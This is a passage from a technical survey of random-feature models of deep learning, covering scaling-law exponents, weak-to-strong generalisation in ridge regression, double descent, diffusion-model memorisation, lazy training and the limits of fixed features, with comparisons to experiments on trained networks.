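With α = 1.5 and an evenly spread θ, the best p grows as C^0.4 and the risk falls as C^(−0.2), so halving the risk takes 32 times the computation. One pass of gradient descent needs about p^1.5 samples to make full use of p features, whereas ridge regression needs only a number proportional to p.

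Paquette and colleagues divide the full range of α and r into four phases, one with three subphases and another with two. The remaining phases have α below 1, where the total input variance grows without bound as d increases. In a large part of the range, including the last row of the table, the best p is proportional to √C. Hoffmann and colleagues reported the same scaling for language models in the 2022 Chinchilla paper. The agreement is suggestive, but it does not identify the cause in language models, because the exponent 1/2 arises from different obstacles in different phases of the random-feature model.

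The theorems concern the deterministic equivalent, which the paper supports with simulations rather than a proof. In one simulation the risk fell as C^(−0.648), close to the predicted exponent of −0.643. In other cases the measured exponent was still changing at the largest sizes that could be simulated in a day on one A100 processor. A straight line fitted to such data would give the wrong exponent for larger models.

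The exponents also depend on the training method. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), accelerated algorithms designed for power-law variances provably achieve better exponents. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) study training that reuses a fixed data set. Their model and target use the same features, so width is not a separate limit. They derive how the best stopping time depends on the power law and the ridge penalty. The finite data set slows learning, and the test error can rise after reaching a minimum.

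### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 and found that GPT-4 outperformed its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Two papers from 2026 reproduce it with random features, where one can calculate the gain.

In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, published in March, a teacher model fits n noisy labels by ridge regression. A student model with its own random features then fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs, without any true labels. The student's risk can fall with a better exponent than the teacher's, but only if the student captures fewer directions than the teacher.

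This happens most easily when the teacher has too small a penalty and has fitted noise. Suppose α = 1.5, r = 1/2, and the teacher is very wide and unpenalised. Its risk does not improve with more data and never falls below about 0.5σ². A student with a suitable penalty, enough features and at least as many inputs as the teacher keeps only the directions worth learning, and its risk falls as n^(−0.6), the best possible rate.

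However, a well-tuned teacher would have reached the same rate, because the paper proves that the best exponent is identical for teacher and student. In this case the student is correcting the teacher's poor regularisation. Calling the student "strong" is slightly misleading, because it may well have fewer features than the teacher.

The student can also improve the exponent when noise is not the teacher's main source of error, even with noiseless labels. It does this by filtering out error caused by the teacher's narrow first layer. This requires r above 1/2, a student wider than its teacher, and several other conditions on the penalties and sample sizes. In simulations with 20,000 input dimensions, the measured errors agreed with the predictions for both kinds of gain. The proven error bound is weaker than the one for a single model because it is not relative to the student's risk. It therefore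 guarantees the predicted rates only in some of these cases.

Oliveira and Paquette isolate the effect of width in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. The teacher has finitely many features but unlimited data and noiseless labels, so only its width limits its accuracy. The student is infinitely wide and learns the teacher's function by gradient descent. If training ran forever, the student would reproduce the teacher's function exactly, including its errors. If training stops at the right time, the student's risk can be of the order of the teacher's risk squared. For example, if predicting zero has a risk of 1, a teacher with a risk of 0.01 could train a student with a risk of order 0.0001.

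The square has a counterpart in the isotropic linear model with unlimited data and no penalty, where the squared bias equals the square of the risk and the rest of the risk is variance from the choice of W. Oliveira and Paquette show that, in general, the teacher's squared bias is at least the square of its risk, and the student's risk cannot fall below that squared bias. Early stopping can only remove the variance, and it does so when the variance lies in directions that the student learns more slowly than the target. It would not work in the isotropic linear case because the student learns every direction at the same speed.

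The full quadratic gain occurs for ReLU features when the target is a polynomial of a single degree (a spherical harmonic) and the teacher is wide enough to learn it. The gain can be smaller for targets that mix degrees. In one example, the target has a large degree-two part and a tiny degree-four part. By the time the student has learned the tiny part, it has also started to fit the teacher's errors, and its best risk is the teacher's risk to the power 5/3. If the teacher is too narrow to learn the degree-four part, the student may improve on the teacher's risk by no more than a constant factor. These results assume that the random network follows its deterministic equivalent.

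### Comparison with measured scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the test loss of language models with N parameters and T training tokens by

((N₀/N)^(a/b) + T₀/T)^b

where N₀, T₀, a and b are constants. If a equals b, this is the same expression as the one Maloney and colleagues propose for tuned ridge regression, with b = α − 1. Kaplan and colleagues measured unequal exponents, while Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained on more data, found them to be about equal. Hoffmann and colleagues also used a different formula, which adds a constant for the unpredictability of text to separate power laws in N and T.

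In the random-feature model, tuned ridge regression gives roughly the first formula. One pass of gradient descent on an evenly spread θ gives separate terms for features and steps, as in the second formula, with exponents that differ by a factor of α. Because the model can produce something close to either formula, a good fit to one of them is weak evidence that language models work like random features.

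The measured exponents for text are also small, below about 0.1. For an evenly spread θ and noiseless labels, that would require α below 1.1. Doubling the number of features would then reduce the error by at most 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as many. The comparison is loose, because language models predict words instead of minimising a squared error, and they learn their features, which can change the exponent.

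The model takes α and r as given, even where it fits well. The theory derives a power law in the risk from a power law in the data, which Maloney and colleagues sum up as "power-law in, power-law out". It does not explain why the variances of images and text follow power laws, or why a given task has a particular r. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* works out how a power law in the raw inputs passes through a random nonlinear layer, but the exponent of the raw inputs still has to be measured.

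## Where trained networks behave as the model predicts

Training a neural network normally changes every layer, so formulas derived for a frozen first layer may not apply to it. Researchers have tested the formulas against trained networks, in some experiments comparing only the shape of a curve and in others checking a predicted number or the mechanism behind it.

### Variance in a trained ResNet

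Yang and colleagues, whose theorem covers the case of unlimited data, also measured bias and variance in trained networks. Their main experiment used ResNet34, an image classifier with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10 at widths from 2 to 64. The number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width, so the largest network had about a thousand times as many weights as the smallest.

Measuring variance requires independent training sets. Yang and colleagues split the 50,000 training images into two disjoint halves of 25,000 and trained one network on each. For two independent predictors f₁ and f₂ with the same distribution,

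E(f₁ − f₂)² = 2 × variance

so half the average squared difference between their outputs on test images estimates the variance. Subtracting this from the test error leaves the squared bias, which here includes any noise in the test labels. They averaged the results over three random splits.

With clean labels, the variance rose and then fell, but the bias fell steadily and by enough that the total error fell throughout. When the researchers replaced some training labels with random ones, the variance peaked higher and the total error showed double descent. When they tested networks on corrupted images, such as blurred ones, most of the extra error came from bias, and variance rose only a little.

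These experiments confirm the shape of the curves but don't show what causes it. The two networks in each pair differed in both their training images and their random initial weights, so the estimate combines all the sources of variance. In the solvable model, a hump can come from the choice of first layer alone, as in the theorem, or from the interaction of data and first layer near the interpolation threshold. Training several initialisations on each of several data sets would help separate these explanations.

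### Predicting the error of pretrained representations

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested a numerical prediction rather than the shape of a curve. For ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, they represented each image by the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights. Ridge regression on these derivatives is a linear approximation to training the whole network. It has far more features than samples, but the features stay fixed during training.

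Generalised cross-validation predicted the test error for many sample sizes and penalties, using only the training error and the eigenvalues of the sample matrix. Over 90% of the predictions had absolute and relative errors within 0.09. The next table shows how closely three kinds of prediction correlated with the measured test error.

| Images and network | Generalised cross-validation | Eigenvalues only | Norm of the fit |
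| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The eigenvalue formula, which assumes an evenly spread target, did worse even though Wei and colleagues chose its signal strength and noise level to match the measured errors. More data increased the norm of the fit while reducing its error, so using the norm to predict error gave the wrong trend.

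Wei and colleagues also used the theory to examine why pretraining helps. They found that it aligned the target better with the high-variance directions of the features. It did not compress the images into fewer important directions, since the variances of the pretrained features fell off more slowly than those of untrained ones. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in the notation of the last section, pretraining lowered the capacity exponent α from about 1.54 to 1.27 and raised the source exponent r from about 0.02 to 0.07. With these values, the theory predicts that the error falls as n^(−0.066) without pretraining and n^(−0.181) with it. The measured exponents were −0.059 and −0.162, so doubling the data cut the error by about 4% without pretraining and 11% with it.

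This is strong evidence that the random-matrix step works on real features, including those learned by a deep network. It doesn't test the theory of the random first layer, because generalised cross-validation takes the features as given. The method also doesn't predict the result of training the network itself. On CIFAR-10, regression on the pretrained network's derivatives misclassified 6.7% of test images, compared with 4.3% for a network whose weights were all trained further on the task. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 19.0% and 15.9%.

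### When diffusion models start to memorise

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The network learns to do this by regression, predicting the noise that researchers have added to real images. The function that minimises the training error is known, and generating images with it reproduces the training set. But models with enough weights to approximate this function often generate new images.

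Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, traced this to the time that memorisation takes. They trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. Copies of training images began to appear after about 300 steps for each photograph in the training set. With 4,096 photographs, the model therefore generates good new images from about 100,000 to 1.2 million steps. Larger training sets also delayed copying when every step used the whole set, so the delay wasn't caused by showing each photograph less often.

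A random-feature calculation with Gaussian data gives the same two times. Gradient descent learns each direction in feature space at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue. When p is far above n and n far above d, the relevant eigenvalues form two groups:

- d eigenvalues of order p/d, which come mainly from the linear part of the activation and don't depend on the number of samples
- n eigenvalues of order p/n, which come from the nonlinear remainder

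The remainder acts as independent noise between different images, but two noisy copies of the same image share a part of it that identifies the image. Each image contributes one such direction with a weight of 1/n, so learning these directions takes time proportional to n. Fitting them produces memorisation, whereas the general solution comes from fitting the first group.

The calculation therefore explains how the two times scale with n, but it doesn't predict the number of steps. Doubling the width of the trained networks roughly halved both times, whereas in the calculation neither time depends on p once p is far above n. In both cases, the ratio of the two times stays roughly constant as the model grows. The experiments covered only three widths, and the face networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, the optimiser that most diffusion models use.

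A sequel, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026), tested a less obvious prediction using a fixed set of m noisy copies of each image, which makes nm training examples. In the paper's random-feature calculation, the test error starts rising when p is comparable to n and peaks much later, when p is proportional to nm. Past the peak, the variance falls, as in ordinary regression, but the bias grows because larger models get closer to the function that memorises the training set. The error therefore settles above its first minimum.

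Networks with between 29,000 and 240 million weights showed the same overall pattern. This supports the mechanism better than another double descent curve would, because the theory predicted that the outcome would differ from that of ordinary regression. Standard training pairs each image with about 2,000 noise patterns, which puts the peak at very large model sizes. A ridge penalty in the calculation, or early stopping in the networks, removed the peak. The best regularised large models outperformed unregularised models of every size.

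### Synthetic data and model size

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, used linear random features to study training on data generated by another model. Suppose real labels follow θ and synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong target θ + δ, where δ has squared length c² and is unrelated to θ. If a share a of the data is synthetic and data is unlimited, the model learns the average target θ + aδ. With isotropic inputs, no penalty and p below d, the synthetic data adds

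a²c²p/d

to the risk. More data with the same share of synthetic labels never removes this error, although it is tiny when a is 1%. A larger model suffers more because it learns more of the false signal along with more of the true one.

When data is limited, the risk added by synthetic labels rises with model size up to the interpolation threshold and falls beyond it. If all the labels are synthetic and d = 2n, the earlier formulas imply an added risk of 0.33c² at p = 0.2n and 1.0c² at p = 0.5n. It is infinite at p = n, then falls to 1.0c² at p = 2n and 0.67c² at p = 4n.

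Dohmatob and colleagues looked for this reversal in GPT-2 language models with 124, 166 and 204 million weights, trained entirely on stories written by another GPT-2 model. The larger models had lower test loss when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the smaller models did better above 30 billion. The direction of this change agrees with the theory, because adding data moves a model out of the overparameterised regime and across the threshold. But nobody measured the threshold's location. Training on 10 billion tokens already meant roughly 50 to 80 tokens per weight, so a simple comparison of weights with tokens would put the threshold at far fewer tokens.

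The paper's test on handwritten digits is harder to interpret. Synthetic labels hurt performance more in wider two-layer networks with both layers trained. The paper places these networks in the interpolation regime and counts the result as agreeing with its theory, but the theory predicts that extra width helps past the interpolation threshold.

### Looking for double descent in current networks

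Double descent still appears in small experiments. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 as width increases. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports it for arithmetic tasks with some wrong labels, under three optimisers.

Other results depend on the details of training. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) trained one-hidden-layer networks on handwritten digits and found only the second descent, with test error falling steadily as width increased. In a similar experiment, *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) found a second descent at widths of about 50 to 1,000, after which the error rose again. Networks with 4,000 to 8,000 hidden units fitted the training data perfectly but had very large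 test errors. Changing the learning rate to 0.01 and training for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) reduced the errors and restored the usual curve. The solvable model doesn't have this dependence on training settings, because ridge regression has a single solution for each penalty.

Test error can also rise and then fall again during training. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) found this in classifiers trained on 7 million simulated particle collisions with unequal class sizes, but not in the same classifiers trained on 800,000 collisions with equal class sizes. The class imbalance may explain the difference, but the two data sets also differ in size.

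Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens and allowed repeated passes through it. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. Once they also tuned the weight decay, the loss fell with each increase in model size from 150 million to 1.4 billion weights. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

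The solvable model makes the same qualitative prediction that larger models perform better when regularisation is tuned. Without tuned regularisation, Kim and colleagues saw the loss rise but did not observe a second descent.

Another result from Kim and colleagues contradicts the solvable model. They estimated that a single, infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, while averaging infinitely many models of 300 million weights would reach 3.34. An ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43. Ruben and colleagues proved that, with random features, an ensemble never beats a single network with the same total number of features if both use their best penalties. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained language models learn different useful features, which a network with a frozen first layer can't do.

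Repeated data can produce a different kind of peak. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million weights, always drawing 10% of the training tokens from repeated documents. Repeating a moderate number of documents a moderate number of times did more harm than repeating a few documents many times or many documents a few times. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens, which raised the loss to that of a model trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation.

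When a linear regression uses only some of the relevant inputs and its training set contains duplicates, its loss also peaks at intermediate repetition. The peak therefore doesn't require anything specific to language models. However, the loss curves match only in shape, and the language models' peaks were modest, at 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition.

Some recent papers use "bias" and "variance" in a different sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures the share of a model's errors that are inconsistent, without retraining the model on new data or from new initial weights. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) disputes this measure. It finds that the original metric is higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of three model families, while four alternative metrics are lower for the largest model in all three. Neither result tests the random-feature model's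 variance curve.

### Are solvable models worth studying?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that solvable models can do for deep learning what the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom did for physics. Those systems are much simpler than most real ones, but solving them exactly gave physicists concepts and mechanisms to look for elsewhere. Simon and colleagues add that any complete theory of deep learning must also cover the simple cases, so solving those cases could be a starting point for it.

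Simon and colleagues discuss networks that are linear in their trainable weights, a class that includes random-feature models. Theory can predict the test error of these networks on real data, and the networks show double descent and scaling laws. Simon and colleagues concede that these models do not capture feature learning, often overestimate how much data a network needs, and lack the difficult optimisation problems of real training.

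*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a solvable model in which some training labels follow a rule and the rest are arbitrary facts to memorise. In this model, a stronger penalty can improve learning of the rule but impair recall of the facts. The same trade-off appeared in a CIFAR-10 task with fixed features, but features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced it.

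Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, question whether it is useful to explain double descent. They point out that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, and suggest that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, may be the reason. They argue that explaining such an edge case is worthwhile only if it improves broader theories. They accept that double descent has sometimes done this, for example by prompting researchers to reconsider the bias–variance trade-off.

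This is a good objection to studying the peak for its own sake, but a weaker one to the formulas. Generalised cross-validation predicts the errors of regression on pretrained features whether or not there is a peak. The theory is also consistent with language-model studies not finding a peak, since those models are usually regularised and trained on far more tokens than they have weights.

Those conditions may change. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%, which would push developers towards larger models and repeated data. Their experiments suggest that regularisation would then matter much more. However, they found the right amount by trial and error rather than deriving it from the theory.

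## What fixed random features cannot do

Suppose the target is a noiseless linear function θ·x, the inputs are isotropic and data is unlimited. If the first layer can be trained, one linear hidden unit is enough, because its weights can become θ. If the first layer is random and frozen, the ridgeless risk is 1 − p/d, as before, so 900 random features miss a tenth of the signal when d = 1,000. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that if p is at most d/2, no readout brings the squared error below 1/4, except for draws of W whose probability shrinks exponentially as d grows.

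A random row of W has an average squared cosine of 1/d with θ, as it does with every other direction. The rows are drawn independently of the target, so their span is guaranteed to contain θ only if it is the whole space.

For linear targets, freezing the features is only a mild limitation. A frozen model with d features fits the target perfectly using d trained weights, as many as the single trained unit has in its first layer, so it needs more width but not more trained weights. A weighted sum of linear features wⱼ·x is also a linear function, in a new direction. Nonlinear features don't combine this way. For example, a weighted sum of functions max(0, wⱼ·x) is generally not of the form max(0, u·x) for any u. Drawing rows until one points the right way is impractical, since with 100 inputs it takes about 10¹⁶ random draws to find one row whose squared cosine with θ exceeds 1/2.

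### Polynomials, one degree at a time

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out how the number of features needed grows for nonlinear targets. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, the rows of W are random unit vectors, and data is unlimited. If p lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) for a whole number ℓ, the best readout fits the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less and misses the rest. The risk therefore falls in steps, near p = d, d², d³ and so on. There are about d^ℓ/ℓ! different products of ℓ inputs, and features with no preferred direction must cover all of them to learn any particular one.

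The same steps appear when p is infinite and the number of samples n limits learning. With fewer than d^(ℓ+1) samples, no kernel method with a rotationally symmetric kernel can learn more than the part of the target up to degree ℓ, whatever its training loss. Kernel ridge regression with a vanishing penalty does learn that part. In the proportional limit, the lowest of these steps, the model learns only the linear part.

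The next table applies the result to the target functions max(0, w·x), a single ReLU unit with w of length 1, and x₁³ − 3x₁, a cubic. The shares for the ReLU follow from the ReLU's expansion in Hermite polynomials.

| Features (or samples) | Highest degree learned | Variance missed, ReLU unit | Variance missed, cubic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d to d² | 1 | 27% | 100% |
| d² to d³ | 2 | 3.3% | 100% |
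| d³ to d⁴ | 3 | 3.3% | 0% |
| d⁴ to d⁵ | 4 | 1.4% | 0% |

With 100 inputs, learning the cubic takes roughly a million features and a million samples, although it depends on only one input. The theorem also requires an activation that contains every degree up to ℓ. Plain ReLU has no odd-degree terms beyond the linear one, so Ghorbani and colleagues used max(0, u − 0.5) in their simulations. Their target was a quadratic function, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half. For d between 20 and 100, random features never beat a constant prediction.

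Another simulation shows that freezing the first layer is only part of the problem. The target was a sum of cubics, each in one input, and each row of W pointed along a randomly chosen input axis. This first layer was also random and frozen, but the risk fell well below that of a constant prediction. Random features usually aren't drawn from a distribution that favours the directions the target uses, and choosing such a distribution requires knowing something about the target.

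### Approximating a single hidden unit precisely

Yehudai and Shamir prove an exponential lower bound for a target that is one ReLU unit, max(0, w·x + b). Their inputs are Gaussian, w has length d³, and b can be as large as about 6d⁴. The features can be any functions of Wx whose size is at most exponential in d, which includes deep networks with random weights. If a weighted sum of such features has a squared error of 1/50 or less, then the number of features times the largest readout weight is at least

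exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c. The bound covers every direction of w, for one particular b. A second theorem allows features of any form, including kernels, but guarantees only that some hard w exists. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the number of features must be exponential even if the readout weights can be arbitrarily large.

The proof adds about 6d² ReLU units, with the same w and different values of b, to form a wave that oscillates along w like a sine. If w is a random vector of length d, the average squared correlation between this wave and any function chosen in advance is exponentially small. Fixed features with moderate readout weights therefore cannot approximate the wave, so there is at least one unit in the sum that they cannot approximate. Rescaling the units gives the theorem.

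The bound applies to very precise approximation. The unit's output typically varies on a scale of d³, so a squared error of 1/50 is a relative squared error of order 1/d⁶. In the table above, somewhat more than d² features capture 97% of the variance of a ReLU unit with no offset. The two results are compatible because the number of features needed for any fixed relative accuracy is polynomial in d, with a higher power for greater accuracy. Gradient descent on a single unit, by contrast, learns such targets efficiently.

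### When training leaves the features alone

Training the first layer does not guarantee that it learns anything useful. Write a two-layer network as

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ aⱼφ(wⱼ·x)

with readout weights aⱼ of order 1 and rows wⱼ of length about 1. If p is large, moving each weight vector by about 1/√p is enough to change the output by order 1, because p small contributions add up. So the network can fit its training data while every hidden unit stays almost where it started. Researchers call this lazy training.

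Because the weights barely move, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the trained network well. This expansion is a linear model whose fixed features are the p random features φ(wⱼ·x) and pd "neural tangent" features xₖφ′(wⱼ·x), which account for small changes in the first layer. With ReLU activations, each unit is a linear function multiplied by a switch that is on when wⱼ·x is positive. Few switches flip in a limited number of small steps, so the pattern of switches stays random.

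Ghorbani and colleagues show that, for the same p, neural tangent features can fit polynomials one degree higher than random features can, but with the same number of trained weights the two do equally well. In the infinite-width limit, the restriction on samples also applies to fully connected lazy networks of any depth, so none of them can beat a constant prediction on x₁³ − 3x₁ until n is close to d³.

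Several changes take a network out of this regime. Replacing the factor 1/√p with 1/p forces each unit to move by an amount of order 1, however wide the network is. This "mean-field" scaling and a related one called μP are the usual choices for studying feature learning at infinite width. A large learning rate has a similar effect. The lazy approximation also fails if the network is too narrow for the size of its training set.

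Training only a few hidden units may give most of the benefit of training them all. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the approximation error of a two-layer network in which only some of the hidden units are trainable. With five-dimensional inputs and a poorly scaled random initialisation, making 4.1% of the units trainable lowers the bound by 90% as much as making all of them trainable. The bound assumes that the trainable units reach an ideal distribution of weights, which training may not find. The measured training errors followed a similar pattern, falling sharply with the first few trainable units and only slightly after that.

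### One large gradient step

A single step of gradient descent on the first layer is still simple enough to analyse. Start with a readout so small that the network's output is close to zero. For squared loss, the step then adds to row wⱼ a multiple of

aⱼ · (1/n) Σ yᵢφ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)xᵢ

The average of φ′ is μ₁, the linear coefficient of the activation, so this is roughly aⱼμ₁v with v = Xᵀy/n. Every row moves along the same vector v, and the whole update is close to a matrix of rank one, which researchers call a spike. For a linear target and isotropic inputs, the squared cosine between v and θ approaches

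1/(1 + (d/n)(1 + σ²))

With three samples per input and σ² = 0.1, this is 0.73, compared with 1/d for a random row. After a large step, all the rows share a direction related to the target, which is also why Gaussian equivalence can fail for trained features.

Ba and colleagues analysed this step for nonlinear two-layer networks in 2022. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) reports that Ba and colleagues found that the spike aligns with the linear part of the target, and that ridge regression on the new features can beat kernel methods with unlearned features if the step is large enough. Later work showed that still larger steps produce several spikes, each of which captures a higher-order part of the target. Another paper calculated the test error by treating the network after the step as a random-feature model with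 a spike added to W. These results assume isotropic inputs, and their formulas must usually be solved numerically.

Training the features for longer can change the exponents of scaling laws. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) solved a linear model with trainable features and power-law data. The weights grow during training, and larger weights speed up later learning. If the source exponent r is above 1/2, the weights settle at a finite size and the exponent is the same as for frozen features. For harder targets, with r below 1/2, the weights keep growing, and the risk after t steps falls as t^(−4r/(1+2r)) instead of the t^(−2r) of frozen features. For an evenly spread θ with α = 1.5, where r = 1/6, the exponent rises from 0.33 to 0.5, and for the hardest targets it almost doubles.

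### When learned features do not help

Bhandarkar and Hanin obtain closed formulas by removing the nonlinearity. They take one gradient step in an infinitely wide linear network with mean-field scaling and any number of layers, then apply ridge regression to the features of layer ℓ. Let K = XXᵀ/d be the table of inner products between training inputs. Before the step, the features of every layer have the same inner products. A step of size η changes those of layer ℓ to

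K + (η²/n²)(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²) KyyᵀK

The change again has rank one and depends on the labels. It is 385 times as strong in layer 10 as in layer 1, so depth can partly substitute for a large step.

Ridge regression on the new features only multiplies the old fit by a constant c, which is at least 1 and equals 1 if there is no penalty. Multiplying by c undoes the penalty's shrinkage in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but leaves the fit shrunk in the others. Near λ = 0, this lowers the bias and raises the variance.

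If the inputs are isotropic, the best ordinary ridge fit beats every fit that uses learned features. The same holds if the inputs have one high-variance direction but the target does not depend on it. If the target does depend on it, learning features can help. Suppose n = d/2, σ² = 0.1, and one direction has variance 11 while the others have variance 1. The theorem then guarantees an improvement if the high-variance direction accounts for more than 13% of the squared length of θ.

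A guaranteed improvement can be small. If the strong direction holds 36% of the squared length, the formulas give a best risk of 0.460 without learned features and 0.451 with them, even for an arbitrarily large step. (Predicting zero would give a risk of 4.6.) One step in a linear network can only rescale a fit that was already linear. Ba and colleagues found gains with isotropic inputs because a nonlinear network can build nonlinear functions of the learned direction.

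### In-context learning with fixed features

Fixed random features can support some abilities that seem to require learned features. One is in-context learning, a model's ability to infer a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Researchers usually study it in transformers, but Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduced it with kernels and random features on a standard test problem.

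A pool of T random vectors β defines the training tasks. Each training input contains L examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is β·xᵢ plus noise for one β in the pool, followed by a new x whose label the model must predict. The test uses tasks from outside the pool. The memorising strategy is to work out which tasks in the pool fit the examples, which is optimal during training but poor on new tasks. The generalising strategy is to perform ridge regression on the L examples, which is optimal for new tasks.

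As the training set grows, a kernel method learns polynomials of increasing degree. It first predicts with the average task in the pool. It then learns a term proportional to (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x, which is cubic in the model's input and predicts with a rough estimate of β. Higher-degree terms come later and pull the predictions towards the tasks in the pool. The model generalises in the middle of this process, before it has fully fitted its training objective.

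Experiments with random features showed the same sequence:

- With d = 4, five examples per input, eight tasks and 8,192 features, the error on new tasks fell below that of the memorising strategy after 100,000 to a million training inputs. It rose again after about 10 million.
- With d = 3, 96 examples and just four tasks, chosen to have zero mean and identity covariance, 65,536 features generalised almost perfectly. The model showed no sign of memorising after 800 million inputs.
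- With d = 8, 15 examples and 16,384 features, the error on new tasks kept approaching that of ridge regression until the pool held about 64 tasks.

On average, the cubic term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of β. This fraction is 96% in the second experiment but only 63% in the third, which partly explains why the third model never quite matched ridge regression.

This result does not contradict the lower bounds, because the useful solution has degree three and polynomially many fixed features can learn cubic polynomials. Turnbull and Simon also drew their features to match a kernel built for this task, which is linear in the final x and leaves out terms the solution does not need. They did this because a generic kernel would have required far more data. They accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient.

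The theory did correctly predict that, in networks that learn features, memorisation depends on how far the pool of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks, matched in mean and covariance. The transformers began to memorise a typical random pool, but kept generalising throughout training when the pool's third and fourth moments also matched those of a Gaussian. The evidence covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, a much simpler setting than language.

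### What else the model leaves out

Ridge regression is convex and has one solution for each positive penalty. Once some hidden units are trainable, the problem is generally not convex, as He and colleagues note. Different training runs can then end at different solutions, and a theory of the random-feature model cannot predict which one a given optimiser will reach.

The model also trains only its last layer. Adding more random layers changes the fixed features, but no layer can build on what another has learned. This matters for hierarchical data, in which a label generates a few hidden variables, each of these generates several more, and the last of these form the input. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites work showing that deep networks can exploit this structure, while shallow ones need an amount of data that quickly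 becomes unmanageable as the input grows.

The exact formulas rely on squared loss, but classifiers and language models usually minimise a logarithmic loss. Earlier examples showed that with such a loss, means and covariances may no longer determine the risk, and the interpolation threshold can move away from p = n. Generalised cross-validation relies on a relation between training error and test error that is also specific to ridge regression.

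Finally, the theorems assume a simple input distribution, which can make random features look either too weak or too strong. Isotropic inputs make them look too weak. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that the intrinsic dimension is about 15 for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, and about 50 for CIFAR-10 images. An input with 784 dimensions has about 308,000 products of two coordinates, while one with 15 dimensions has only 120. This comparison is rough because real images do not lie in a flat 15-dimensional space, but Ghorbani and colleagues also expect the number of features needed to depend on the smaller dimension when the data lie close to a subspace.

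Gaussian inputs are completely described by their mean and covariance, so they can hide a weakness of random features. In other data, the signal may appear only in higher-order statistics, and Cornacchia and Massoulié cite such problems where neural networks succeed and random-feature models fail.

Their own theorem concerns inputs that are noisy copies of a few hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1, with a label that can be any function of those variables. Taking one gradient step on the first layer and then training the readout learns the label from a number of samples that grows only as a power of log d. The theorem requires a strong signal, a fixed number of hidden variables and a polynomial activation. With isotropic inputs, by contrast, a trained shallow network typically needs a number of samples that grows as a power of d, where the power depends on the target.
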